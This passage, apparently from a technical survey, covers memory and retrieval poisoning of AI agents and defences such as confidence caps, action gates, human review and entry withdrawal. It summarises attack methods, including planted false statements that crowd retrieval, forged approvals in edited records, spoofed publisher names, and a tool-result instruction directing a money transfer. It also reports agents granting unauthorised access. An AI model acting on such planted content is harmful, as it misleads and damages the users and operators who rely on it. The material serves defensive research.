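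An undecided check leaves the limit at p if true and false claims are equally likely to come out undecided. This limit may be too high, because an attacker has good reason to choose claims that nobody can check.

A second pass would raise 0.95 to about 0.99, but only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also assumes independence when it combines three checks, each with a confidence of 0.9, into an overall confidence of 0.999 (1 − 0.1³). Three searches of the same outdated copy of the code would all miss the deletion of S, so they should count as one check.

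No study seems to have tested a cap set this way, and the numbers above are illustrative. An operator would have to estimate q, r, s and u by investigating a sample of retrieved entries thoroughly enough to learn which were true.

### Why the catalogue's average is misleading

The share q has to be measured on what the agent retrieves for a particular question, because an attacker can dominate the results for one question with very few entries. Karunanidhi planted false statements in the memory for LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. Each of 120 questions had three false statements, worded much like the question. These made up 1.2% of the store but 20% of the retrieved entries, and a false statement ranked first for every question. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

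With r = 0.9, the limit is 0.89 using the store-wide figure of 1.2%, and 0.72 using the retrieved share of 20%. Even 0.72 is too high for an agent that relies only on the top result, because that result was always poisoned in this test and its limit should have been zero.

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) reports similar crowding in a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. On average, planted passages took about four of the top ten places in both retrieval systems tested. The researchers put the passages directly into the list of candidates to be ranked, but a real attacker would first have to get them onto that list.

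An operator rarely knows q for a question in advance. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) suggests treating it as a warning sign when most of the results come from one tight cluster of recent documents that hardly any other query retrieves. A system could apply a lower cap on confidence in such cases. In a catalogue of software findings, however, honest entries about a new function would often show the same sign, since they are also recent, similar to one another and rarely needed.

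### Firm wording and weak labels

Writing the permitted confidence, or a warning, next to the entry would be the simplest way to apply a cap, but there is good reason to doubt that it works. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested agents that grant, deny or escalate requests for access to company resources. In the main tests, a user called Alice had view-only permission, but the agent's memory described her as an administrator.

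Part of the problem arises when a system stores a casual remark as fact. Kwon gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, five versions of a casual remark about Alice's promotion, and both stored it as an unqualified fact every time. In one case, an aside between a mention of a broken coffee machine and a goodbye became "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026".

All five remarks state the promotion outright, although Kwon calls them hedged. The products mainly removed the sign that a user had mentioned it in passing. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, is better evidence that real hedges disappear. Zep recorded rumours as facts for 11 of 12 subjects, but never did so with claims containing "probably".

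An agent can make unauthorised grants even without an attacker. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but later lost that status. When the same conversation mentioned the change, both mem0 and LangMem recorded it, and the agent made no unauthorised grants. When the conversation didn't mention it, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

Kwon put the false claim directly into the prompt in different forms to find out what the agents were responding to. The table shows how often three of the five models granted Alice access she shouldn't have had.

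| Form of the claim that Alice is an administrator | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to a user | 81% | 79% | 81% |
| Attributed to a forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests. In a separate test, agents granted everything an administrator was entitled to and refused only requests that needed a higher rank. Firm wording mattered far more than the source of the claim. The one clear exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate fell to 47% when the claim came from a user.

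Some expressions of doubt had little effect. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like the same claim stated flatly. Sonnet granted access in 19 such cases, even though its explanations mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of them. When Alice really was an administrator but the memory flatly called her a viewer, all three models tested denied her legitimate requests every time, so the agents weren't simply inclined to approve requests.

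Kwon then added an "unverified" label to the record that mem0 had stored. Unauthorised grants fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model, and Sonnet's rate was the highest. When the memory was correct, the label led Haiku to escalate 74% of the requests it should have decided, though Qwen-2.5-72B escalated none.

In the access tests, directly ordering the models not to trust the memory stopped them from wrongly granting access. But all five models then escalated every request, including those where the memory was correct. The memory was their only information about Alice's rank, so without it they had no basis for a decision.

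Adding a second source restored correct decisions. Kwon gave three models access to a company directory that listed Alice as a viewer. They made the right decision every time without escalating, even when the memory was worded flatly, and they still granted legitimate requests when the memory and the directory agreed. But the directory was always right, and the prompt called it authoritative, so the models only had to follow the source they had been told to prefer.

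Telling the storing model to preserve any expression of doubt also helps. When Kwon did this, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on firm, genuine statements. The instruction does not protect against an attacker who states a lie firmly.

The scenarios are constructed and most of the models are small or fairly old, so the percentages don't measure how often a working agent would make the same mistake. Kwon also tested verbal labels, not numerical limits. But a number in the context is only another label, and the model can ignore it, as Sonnet did with doubts it had stated itself.

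### Limiting what the agent may do

A more dependable cap would sit in software outside the model and control which actions a finding can support. The right threshold depends on the action. As before, let g be the gain from acting on a right finding and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Acting pays, on average, if pg > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (L + g)

If an error does as much harm as a right finding does good, the agent needs a confidence above 0.5. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold is 0.91, and at a hundred times it is 0.99. With one retrieved entry in ten poisoned, the unchecked entry about S could support a note to a colleague. It could support approving a minor change only if it passed the check, and even then it could not support a change to the payment system.

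Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, develop this idea into a gate called AMV-Guard. In their example, an agent that remembers a shipping address from 60 days ago can send routine documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best decision moves from acting to checking to declining as the possible harm grows. If the check is imperfect and the possible harm is large enough, even a passed check can't justify the action, so the agent should decline without checking.

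They tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where some of the agent's memories had gone out of date.

| Policy | Harmful approvals | Cost of checking | Actions allowed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 67% | 0 | 100% | 68% |
| Check everything first | 24% | 1.98 | 63% | 75% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44% | 74% |

AMV-Guard allowed fewer actions but still allowed all the safe ones, and the agent completed more tasks than without a gate. A separate measure of harm fell from 69% to 7%. The researchers designed the outdated memories themselves and tuned the gate on other scenarios from the same environment. When they moved its core to a second environment, AppWorld, it lost a little accuracy on safe actions and completed slightly fewer tasks than the comparison policy.

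The gate must also identify which memories an action depends on. AMV-Guard uses a language model and a set of rules to do this. In a code review, the action may be just "approve", with no mention of S. A cautious designer could apply the lowest limit of any entry in the agent's context, but one doubtful entry would then block unrelated actions.

Restrictions can also apply to how a finding is used inside the catalogue. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a system that accepts records of work from outside tools. If a tool can't prove that its record is genuine, people and agents can still see the record, but the system won't use it to promote a memory or authorise an action. The restriction depends on whether anyone can verify the record, not on the source's reputation. Under such a rule, agents could use the entry about S only as a lead.

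### Scores that a model assigns

A confidence cap needs a check status that reflects evidence. Some systems rely instead on a model's impression of the entry, and Sunil and colleagues show how this can both admit bad entries and reject good ones. Their hospital system gave each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model judged whether the entry's code was safe, relevant and consistent with the known answer, and further checks adjusted the score. Only entries that scored above a threshold entered the memory.

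When GPT-4o-mini served as both agent and guard, no candidate scored above 0.4. The system rejected all 23, including the harmless ones, and the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned. A second filter, meant to screen entries at retrieval, would have removed none of them.

Sunil and colleagues describe the result as a "confidence filter" that let attacks through because the model assigned them high confidence. They recommend calibrating the threshold, but no threshold could have separated the poisoned entries from the 28 harmless ones, because all 82 scored 1.0. Recalibrating the score would make more sense. In this run, a score of 1.0 justified a confidence of only about 0.34, the share of those entries that were harmless. That figure would be higher in ordinary use, where attacks make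 up less of the traffic.

*MemGuard* bases its scores more firmly on logs and test results. It activates a record only if the verifier's score for the task is at least 0.70 and its confidence is at least 0.60. But the confidence figure partly measures whether repeated judgements agree, so making the same mistake every time does not lower that part of the figure.

### Age

Even a confirmed finding becomes less certain as the world changes. Suppose facts of a given kind have a chance m of changing each month, and r counts only whether honest entries were right when written. After t months, the limit for an unchecked entry is

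(1 − q)r(1 − m)^t

With m = 0.02, the limit of 0.81 falls to 0.76 after three months and 0.64 after a year. The right rate depends on the kind of fact. A service's port number may change with the next migration, while the rules of a file format may stay the same for decades.

Shaikh's agents apply the same 90-day decay, offset by confirmations, to their notes on every type of weakness. Shaikh doesn't test whether the decay helps, and leaves a comparison with an empty store to future work. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), no method of decay had a significant advantage in a test of retrieval from chat histories. For confidence caps, what matters is whether decay makes confidence more accurate, and the test is weak evidence on that.

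Decay is a weak defence against poisoning because it lowers confidence in older, true entries more than in newly planted false ones. Counting every successful use of an entry as a confirmation can make this worse. Only a new check against outside evidence should reset the decay.

### Copies of one source

Repetition can raise confidence without adding any evidence. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four memory systems an outdated answer to each of 190 questions. In one condition, the agent retrieved the old answer six times and stored a new version after each retrieval. The researchers then added a verified correction. Afterwards, agents answered 64% to 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 98% when they had retrieved the old answer without storing new versions. The extra versions kept crowding the retrieval results over 30 further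 queries.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured how such copies affect calculated confidence. Language-model agents wrote reports from the same document, and a simple method combined the reports as if they were independent. The range it calculated contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32, because the range had become far too narrow.

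A formula that Bara discusses gives a better count. If the errors in m reports from one source have a correlation of ρ, the reports are worth about

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. Bara estimated a correlation of about 0.72 between errors in repeated readings of the same source. At that level, 32 reports are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of further copies would bring the total to 1.5.

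*Belief Memory* (2026) uses a rule that can raise confidence when the same evidence is counted more than once. When new evidence seems to support a stored conclusion, the system combines the two confidence scores a and b as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Three pieces of evidence at 0.6 therefore give 0.94, even if the second and third are copies of the first. *Belief Memory* notes that its scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a cap should not be set as if they were.

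Comparing the wording of entries won't reliably identify copies, because agents may describe the same source differently or reach identical wording through independent investigations. Bara tested a method that grouped similar reports. Changing the wording shifted the method's estimate of the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources shifted it by only 0.04. A catalogue therefore needs provenance linking each entry to its evidence.

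Li and colleagues used such links to admit only one entry per source and to exclude old entries that a verified correction had replaced. These rules and a final check of the answer against the correction together raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. The benchmark supplied the links, but a working catalogue would have to record them. When the correction was missing or unreliable, so that nothing better replaced the removed entries, the method lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%.

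### One source's share of the context

Karunanidhi first tried to contain poisoned entries by ranking them lower. Aegis adds a weighted trust score to a weighted similarity score, so a close enough match can make up for low trust. With the original weights, an untrusted entry could outrank a trusted one if its similarity was more than 0.175 higher. The poisoned entries' similarity was 0.32 higher, and accuracy under attack was 32% with the defence and 30% without it.

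Raising the weight on trust increased the necessary advantage to 0.544, and accuracy under attack rose to 48%. Karunanidhi then planted no poison and labelled the genuine evidence as untrusted, as might happen if it came from a web page. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4% because the system retrieved none of that evidence for any of the 120 questions. The agent mostly declined to answer, which is safer than answering wrongly, but the memory had become almost useless.

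Karunanidhi proposes limiting the share of the context that untrusted entries can fill. This would cap q however similar the poisoned entries were to the question, while leaving room for genuine evidence from an untrusted source. Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested the limit, and its size would matter a good deal. The attack reduced accuracy to 30% with poisoned entries in three of the 15 retrieved places, so a limit of one fifth would not have excluded any of them.

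An attacker may also get around a limit applied to each source separately by posing as several sources. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports tests of models that make forecasts from news articles, some of them planted. Accepting only the 2,000 most frequent publishers completely stopped articles from unknown sites, but relabelling the same articles with the names of accepted publishers restored the attack's full strength. A limit by source therefore needs provenance that the writer of an entry can't forge.

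The same paper describes a defence in which the model makes a separate forecast from each article and the system takes the median. This nearly eliminated the effect of one planted article and improved forecasts when there was no attack. But when five of about seven forecasts came from planted articles, those five controlled the median. Adding a limit on each source's share could keep planted articles in the minority, provided the attacker couldn't invent more sources.

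### What a cap costs

A cap will sometimes block true findings. If unchecked entries are right 81% of the time, blocking all of them stops about four true findings for every false one. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if a false finding does more than about four times as much harm as a true one does good. A single strict cap would be a mistake for low-stakes work, where it would act much like Kwon's order to distrust everything. A cap that varies with the action blocks a finding only where acting on it would do more harm than good on average.

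Even then, a cap discards some information. It sets the same limit for every unchecked claim to which the model assigns high confidence, though some of these claims may have good support and others none. For instance, the model may have learned in training that a well-known library cleans its input. An operator could give claims that fit what the model learned in training a separate status and a higher limit, after measuring how often such claims are true.

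That would not help with a team's undocumented conventions. An entry recording one will stay blocked for high-stakes actions until someone who knows the convention confirms it.

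## Human review of catalogue entries

Reviewers of a shared catalogue may have hundreds of entries to confirm each week. They can admit an entry so that agents can recall it, raise its status so that agents can rely on it for more (for instance, under a higher confidence cap), or withdraw it, which should stop agents from recalling it.

| Decision | What the reviewer has to find out | What the reviewer needs to see |
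|---|---|---|
| Admit | Whether the claim is true and no broader than its evidence | The original wording, the provenance and the evidence |
| Raise status | Whether anyone has checked the claim again, independently | The evidence behind each confirmation, and earlier versions in case the wording has changed since |
| Withdraw | What the entry has already affected | Earlier versions, and which agents used the entry and what they wrote afterwards |

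The original wording matters because findings often lose their signs of doubt when they are stored. A reviewer who sees only the confident sentence "function S cleans this input" has no reason to object. The mistake would be obvious if the reviewer also saw the original comment, in which a programmer was only planning to write S.

### Admitting entries

In *VerificAgent*, Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested human review on an agent that operates the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint through the screen. They gave the agent expert notes and let it practise on 50 tasks, storing lessons as it went. Experts then corrected or deleted the wrong lessons, with suggestions from an AI tool. The researchers froze the reviewed notes and lessons so the agent couldn't add to them during the test.

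On 36 PowerPoint tasks, OpenAI's computer-use model succeeded 25% of the time with no notes or lessons, 47.2% with unreviewed lessons and 52% with reviewed ones. Most of the gain therefore came with the unreviewed lessons, and review added the equivalent of about two tasks. With reviewed lessons, a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, improved from 0% to 40% on Excel, but on only 10 tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to plant 60 harmful instructions in the agent's memory. Automatic filters stopped 47, and human reviewers removed the other 13. This is a small sample, and reviewers who miss one such entry in five would still catch all 13 about 5% of the time. Some of the instructions were also easy to recognise as dangerous, such as one telling the agent never to ask before deleting old versions of files, while the entry about S has no such warning sign.

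People can find a well-made false entry convincing. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft false company policies, which led agents to include customer or patient ID numbers in reports that should have left them out. Three annotators, who didn't know the study was about security, rated each draft as if someone had submitted it to a compliance database. The researchers kept only the drafts the annotators found plausible and of little concern.

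Because of that selection, the study can't show how often reviewers would be fooled. But a fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote dozens of drafts that passed. The annotators judged only the text. A reviewer who also asked which department had issued the policy would be more likely to catch a fake.

Later work has tried letting models decide what to admit. In Zhu and colleagues' Execute-Distill-Verify method, two models each attempt a task twice, and a third compares the four attempts and drafts lessons. A lesson enters the store only if the first two models both approve it.

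The two models rejected 60% and 68% of the wrong lessons when used separately. Requiring both to approve a lesson raised the rejection rate to 88%, but the share of correct lessons kept fell from about 90% to 82%. If the models made their mistakes independently, about 13% of wrong lessons would get past both (0.40 × 0.32). The actual figure was 12%, so the second vote added information. But the percentages would fit a pool of only 125 lessons, in which case that 12% is three lessons.

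Zhu and colleagues warn that unanimous approval doesn't guarantee correctness. Different models may share an error, and a model that misunderstood a task while attempting it may still misunderstand it when it votes. The reviewers also judge from existing records and don't rerun the task.

### Review in public stores

Public stores have kept people involved. In June 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) launched a public store for agents. Under its instructions, agents are to show each draft to the person they work for before publishing. Other agents and developers who try the same problem later report their results. According to InfoQ's *Stack Overflow for Agents* (2026), every contribution belongs to a human account, and agents can't publish without review and approval.

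The person whose agent wrote the draft is well placed to judge it, since they know what the agent was doing. But an attacker can approve their own agent's draft, so the owner's approval mainly protects against honest mistakes. Linking drafts to accounts adds a little more protection, because moderators can then hold someone responsible.

Mozilla.ai's *cq exchange* has a similar arrangement for private entries, which people accept or reject on a web page. At launch, Mozilla.ai was still working out how to review outsiders' nominations to the public collection.

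The post introducing the *cq* project proposes that knowledge should earn trust "through use, not authority". That is a reasonable aim, but agents can confirm an entry without checking it. A reviewer deciding whether to raise an entry's status therefore needs to know what each confirming agent checked.

### Five hundred entries a week

Suppose a catalogue receives 500 new entries a week, of which 2% are false. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each entry, catch 80% of the false ones and wrongly flag 5% of the true ones. The weekly totals are then:

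- time spent: 500 × 10 minutes, or about 83 hours
- false entries caught: 10 × 0.8 = 8
- false entries missed: 2
- true entries wrongly flagged: 490 × 0.05, or about 25

That workload amounts to two full-time jobs, or about ten hours for each false entry caught. Three out of four flags are wrong, so reviewers who delete everything they flag will remove three true entries for every false one.

Review still cuts the share of false entries from 2% to about 0.4%. In the earlier illustration of an unsupervised agent, recall did more good than harm only if that share was below 1.1%, so with these numbers human review would be enough to make unsupervised recall worthwhile.

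Nguyen and colleagues timed experienced annotators who used a tool that highlighted suspicious phrases and let them accept or edit an entry with one click. They reviewed 50 entries in about 7 minutes, or 8.4 seconds each, compared with 72 seconds each with a spreadsheet. At the faster rate, 500 entries would take 70 minutes.

But a reviewer can't search a codebase for S in eight seconds, and can only judge whether the entry sounds right. This is how Ahad and colleagues' annotators came to accept false policies. Nguyen and colleagues report how long the reviews took, but not whether the faster ones caught as many errors. Highlighting could even make reviewers less likely to notice a false sentence that the tool left unmarked.

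Another risk is tired approval, where a reviewer accepts entries out of habit. When 98% of entries are true, approving the next one without reading it is nearly always the right decision, so the habit forms easily. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, six false entries would get in each week and make up about 1.3% of those admitted. That is above the 1.1% limit again, even though the reviewers worked the same hours and approved every admitted entry.

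The timing study can't show how soon this would happen, because each memory had only 50 entries. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the pace would hold beyond 200 entries. They expect a constantly running agent to produce thousands of memory events a day, more than reviewers could handle. An operator could measure reviewers' attention directly by mixing a few entries known to be false into the queue, then removing any that reviewers approve.

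It may be better to review fewer entries carefully. Two models could vote first, as in Zhu and colleagues' method, with people examining only the entries the models reject. At the rates measured for that method, the models would reject about 97 of the 500 entries, including roughly nine of the ten false ones. Reviewing those 97 would take 16 hours, about a fifth of the time needed to review all 500. If the reviewers were as accurate as before, about three false entries would enter the catalogue each week instead of two, and only about four true ones would be wrongly flagged.

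The weak point is the 403 entries that no person sees. The models' rates come from customer-service lessons that nobody was trying to falsify, whereas an attacker could write entries to win the vote. So people should also examine entries that could do a lot of harm, however the models vote. These include entries that could be used to justify a payment or waive a security check, entries that many agents recall, and claims that agents cannot check.

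Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the rest to estimate how many are false. If about 0.3% of those entries are false, as in this example, a weekly sample of 50 will usually contain none, so a useful estimate would take months of samples.

### Changes after approval

An entry can become false after a reviewer has approved it. In an attack that almost always worked, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues edited the record of an existing function. The edited record described the function's database queries as safe and its input cleaning as compliant with a recognised security standard. It also named the security team as reviewer, although no such review had taken place.

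If a catalogue stores approval as an ordinary field, anyone who can edit an entry can forge its approval. An approval should therefore apply to one exact version of the text, and any edit should cancel it. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a signed record that links each entry's current state to the event that created or changed it. An attacker's edit would lack a valid signature.

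Read-only access is simpler. If the agents' connection can only query the database, an attacker can't use it to change entries. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend this as the main barrier because it usually takes one configuration change and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. It doesn't stop changes made by an administrator or by the software that imports data, and it blocks the legitimate writes that a catalogue built by agents needs. One compromise is to let agents write to a queue of proposals and keep the approved entries read-only.

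Keeping earlier versions of the database helps reveal some changes. When the models could compare the database before and after the attack, they detected that an invented function was new. The comparison didn't expose edits to an existing function, and a person reading the version history could easily miss them too. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest checking whether the code changed at the same time, as it normally would for a real security fix. They haven't tested this either.

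An entry can also go out of date and remain approved even if no one edits it. The system could return an entry to the review queue whenever someone changes the code it cites. An entry about a team convention may cite no code, so it needs a date for its next review.

### Blaming the model

Someone has to suspect a false entry before anyone can withdraw it. As an illustration, Ahad and colleagues describe a company whose agents start putting customer ID numbers in reports to the board. The company blames the model and retrains it. The problem goes away for one reporting cycle and then returns, because the cause is a false policy in the agents' shared memory. The researchers didn't run a retraining experiment, but their explanation is sound, since retraining changes the model's weights and not the stored policy.

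The researchers tested whether existing methods for diagnosing agent failures would find the cause. In 64 cases where a planted policy had caused the harm, one method attributed it to the model every time. A second attributed it to the model in half the cases and to the memory in the other half, and a third was inconclusive in all of them. Most of the agents ran on small models, but the diagnostic problem doesn't depend much on model size, because an agent that follows a false policy can behave exactly like one that was badly trained.

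Ahad and colleagues prove a version of this. For any record of behaviour produced with a poisoned memory, a misaligned model with a clean memory could have produced the same record. The proof applies to audits that examine only the model and its behaviour. A team that can also change the memory can simply run the task again without the catalogue. If the ID numbers disappear, something in the catalogue contributed to the problem.

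Their own method looks for the particular entry that caused the violation. It removes entries one at a time, starting with those that agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task until the violation stops. This identified the planted policy in 21 of the 24 attacks where the violation could be reproduced, and flagged no entry in 14 clean cases. In the other three attacks, the model kept including patient identifiers after the policy was removed, apparently because it had picked up the pattern from other records in the memory.

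The search takes many runs in a large catalogue, because each removal requires new ones. It can also fail if two false entries support the same error, because removing one leaves the other in place. A record of which entries the agent used would shorten the search considerably.

### Withdrawing an entry

Marking an entry as withdrawn doesn't necessarily stop agents from acting on it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a cancelled company policy and its replacement. In one scenario, only the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release.

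Two of the systems, Graphiti with its normal settings and mem0 with its usual filter switched off, returned both policies and always ranked the cancelled one first. Both systems had marked the old policy as cancelled, but the agents received only the text of the policies. The agents took the forbidden action in 43% of 1,620 trials.

Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts lowered this only to 37%, because they couldn't tell which policy was outdated. Filtering out cancelled entries before the agents saw them lowered it to zero.

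The filter works only if the system has recorded the cancellation. Shen and colleagues gave the five systems ordinary text announcing the new policy and left them to work out that the old one was cancelled. Three never marked it as cancelled. Graphiti did so in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep doesn't show the mark to the applications that use it. A reviewer should therefore set an entry's status directly, then run the kind of search an agent would run to check that the entry no longer appears.

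Copies are harder to remove. *MemoryDojo* separately tracks how long the original poisoned entry survives and whether its content spreads into entries that agents write or rewrite later. Withdrawing the original doesn't remove content that has already spread. Suppose an agent recalled the entry about S in May and then recorded that the login page was safe from this attack. The new entry doesn't mention S, so searching for the function's name wouldn't find it. To trace it, the reviewer needs to know which agents used the original and what they wrote next.

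Rollback avoids this problem by restoring the whole catalogue to an earlier version. *ChronoMem* (2026) applies version control and rollback to agent memory. But a simple rollback also discards everything true that agents have learned since that version. At 500 entries a week, going back four weeks would remove 2,000 entries, about 1,960 of them true if 2% are false. A rollback also does not reverse anything an agent did because of the false entry, such as approving a change.

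Better records of where entries came from allow more selective repairs. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for operations on agent memory, reports a comparison of seven ways to clean up a poisoned store. Deleting entries from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Looking for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing.

None of the automatic methods could deal with a false instruction inside an otherwise accurate entry from a trusted source, because deleting the entry would also remove the accurate part. The recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person, who could keep the accurate part and correct the rest.

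Another approach is to make suspicious entries harder to retrieve without deleting them. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, give each entry a weight w between 0 and 1 and rank entries by

score = w × cos(query, entry)

An entry with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 scores only 0.09, so it will rarely reach an agent. The system sets the weights by adding a little random noise to each entry's embedding and measuring how stable the entry is. Unusually unstable entries lose weight over repeated rounds. Stable entries that have proved useful regain weight, so a true entry that was marked down by mistake can recover.

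On a medical-records task with GPT-5.4-mini, this lowered AgentPoison's success rate from 100% to 2.14% and raised accuracy on ordinary questions from 71% to 85%. MINJA's success rate fell from 91% to 1.6%.

Liu and colleagues assume that only a small share of entries are poisoned, and they tested their method on deliberate attacks. It may not help with entries that have gone stale, because removing a function from the code doesn't change the embedding of a sentence about it.

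## Testing the defences together

Every defence lets some false entries through, so a careful operator would use several. Combining defences helps less if they miss the same entries.

Suppose that human review misses 20% of false entries, the verification pass misses 25% of those that remain, and the confidence cap lets 10% of the rest affect an action. The share that gets through all three is

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

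These illustrative numbers might suit a claim like "function S cleans this input", which a reviewer or a verifier can compare with the code. A false claim about a team's undocumented convention is harder to catch. Reviewers who don't know the convention might miss 80% of such claims, and a verifier with nothing to check them against would miss all of them. With the same cap, the share is

0.80 × 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8%

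That is 16 times as many. Honest mistakes will be a mixture of the two kinds, but an attacker will choose the second.

Average miss rates hide this. Suppose a tenth of the false entries in a test are impossible to check. Review then misses 26% on average and verification 32.5%, and multiplying these by the cap's 10% predicts that 0.85% get through. The correct figure for that mixture is 1.25%, and for an attacker who plants only uncheckable claims it is still 8%. The correct calculation uses conditional rates:

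P(all three fail) = P(review fails) × P(verification fails, given that review failed) × P(the cap fails, given that both failed)

Multiplying the plain averages gives the same answer only if the defences fail independently. Review and verification probably don't fail independently, because both need evidence from outside the entry. The cap depends on the entry's check status, so it can work even when nobody recognises the falsehood. If a stricter cap let only 1% of uncheckable claims affect an action, the 8% would fall to 0.8%, but the agent could no longer use many true conventions. Switching recall off would reduce the figure to zero, but the agent could then use none of those conventions.

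Combining defences won't help much if they miss the same false findings, and there is little direct evidence about how their failures overlap. In the customer-service experiment where two models voted on lessons, the models' mistakes were close to independent, but no one was attacking the system. Pan and colleagues tested five defences one at a time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best, Task Shield, lowered the average success rate of their attacks by 4.5 percentage points, but 1.2% of the answers that were correct without it became wrong. Three kinds of poisoning still succeeded more than 60% of the time with Task Shield, and none of the other four defences did better against them.

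### What to measure

A test of several defences needs at least six measures.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Entry into the store | False claims that end up in the catalogue, out of those the agent came across |
| Retrieval | Later tasks in which a false entry, or a copy of it, reaches the agent's context |
| Adoption | Retrieved false claims that the agent adopts |
| Harmful action | Later tasks in which the harm actually happens |
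| Rejection of true entries | True entries that a defence blocks, deletes or marks down |
| Task success without an attack | Ordinary tasks completed with the defences on and nothing planted |

A defence that rejects everything gets a perfect score on the first four, so the last two matter just as much.

How the false entry gets into memory also affects which defences a test covers. *MemSecBench* (2026) gives full credit only to tests in which the agent stores the malicious content during an ordinary task. If researchers insert the content directly, they bypass any defence that acts when an entry is stored. The benchmark also requires proof of harm outside the agent's text, such as a changed file or a message that a service received. Tests should also retrieve the entry through the product's normal route, since some models treat a claim from a tool differently from the same claim pasted into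 a prompt.

Averages can mislead here as well. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports separate results for requests close to the attacker's goal and requests far from it. In its tests of agents' actions, agents retrieved the poisoned memory for 94% to 98% of close requests and 13% to 18% of distant ones. Attacks succeeded from start to finish in 3% to 66% of close cases, depending on the set-up, and in at most 5% of distant ones. Because attacks so rarely succeed on distant requests, almost any defence would look good on a benchmark made up mostly of them.

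### Thirteen attacks on document search

Earlier tests mostly concerned fixed collections of documents. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences on systems that search such a collection before answering. Seven of the attacks were meant to produce a particular wrong answer, and six were meant to make the system refuse to answer. In the main tests, GPT-4o-mini read the five closest matches to each question.

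On a standard set of questions, the seven wrong-answer attacks succeeded 51–97% of the time without a defence. A filter for statistically unusual text made almost no difference (50–98%). RobustRAG, which changes how the system uses the retrieved texts, reduced the success rates to 23–31%. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with other changes, reduced them to 3–6%. This is some evidence for combining defences, though the researchers conclude from their wider tests that TrustRAG gives only partial protection.

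The same results show why a test has to measure the harm that defences do. An operator facing only the Phantom attack would have been better off with no defence. The attack achieved nothing on these questions, and the undefended system answered 99% of them correctly. Accuracy fell to 82% with TrustRAG. It fell to 69% with a defence based on paraphrasing, and the system refused to answer 30% of the questions.

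Correct documents also offered some protection, as correct entries did in the hospital test. When the researchers added many more texts with the right answers, the success rate of one version of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 3%, and that of the most persistent attack fell from 88% to 20%.

One of the benchmark's tests found that agents that retrieve past solutions are vulnerable. But the benchmark's attackers add text to a collection that the system reads and does not write to, and it tests each defence separately. Newer benchmarks cover agents that write their own memories and act on them later. For example, *AgentLAB* (2026) has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, and memory poisoning is one of its five kinds of long-running attack.

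### One planted instruction, up to sixty tasks

Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft built *MemoryDojo* to see what happens to a planted instruction as an agent keeps working. The benchmark has 155 series of tasks, each 3 to 60 sessions long. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one domain (office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack). Another 31 mix the domains, and the last 31 repeat those mixed series with about 48 ordinary conversations already in the agent's memory.

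The attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool result, usually in the first session. Each session starts with an empty context, so the text can influence later tasks only through memory. The attacker's goals include a $10 transfer to a particular account and a favourable recommendation of a particular hotel. Most of the attacks use instructions rather than false findings, so the results might differ for a claim about S.

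The researchers also had a language model revise the planted text over several rounds, using feedback from a separate practice environment. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna in the single-domain series. All columns except "original text" show results for the revised text.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected, original text | Later tasks affected, revised text | Series with at least one affected task |
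|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 21% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 8% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 15% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 8% | 21% | 40% |
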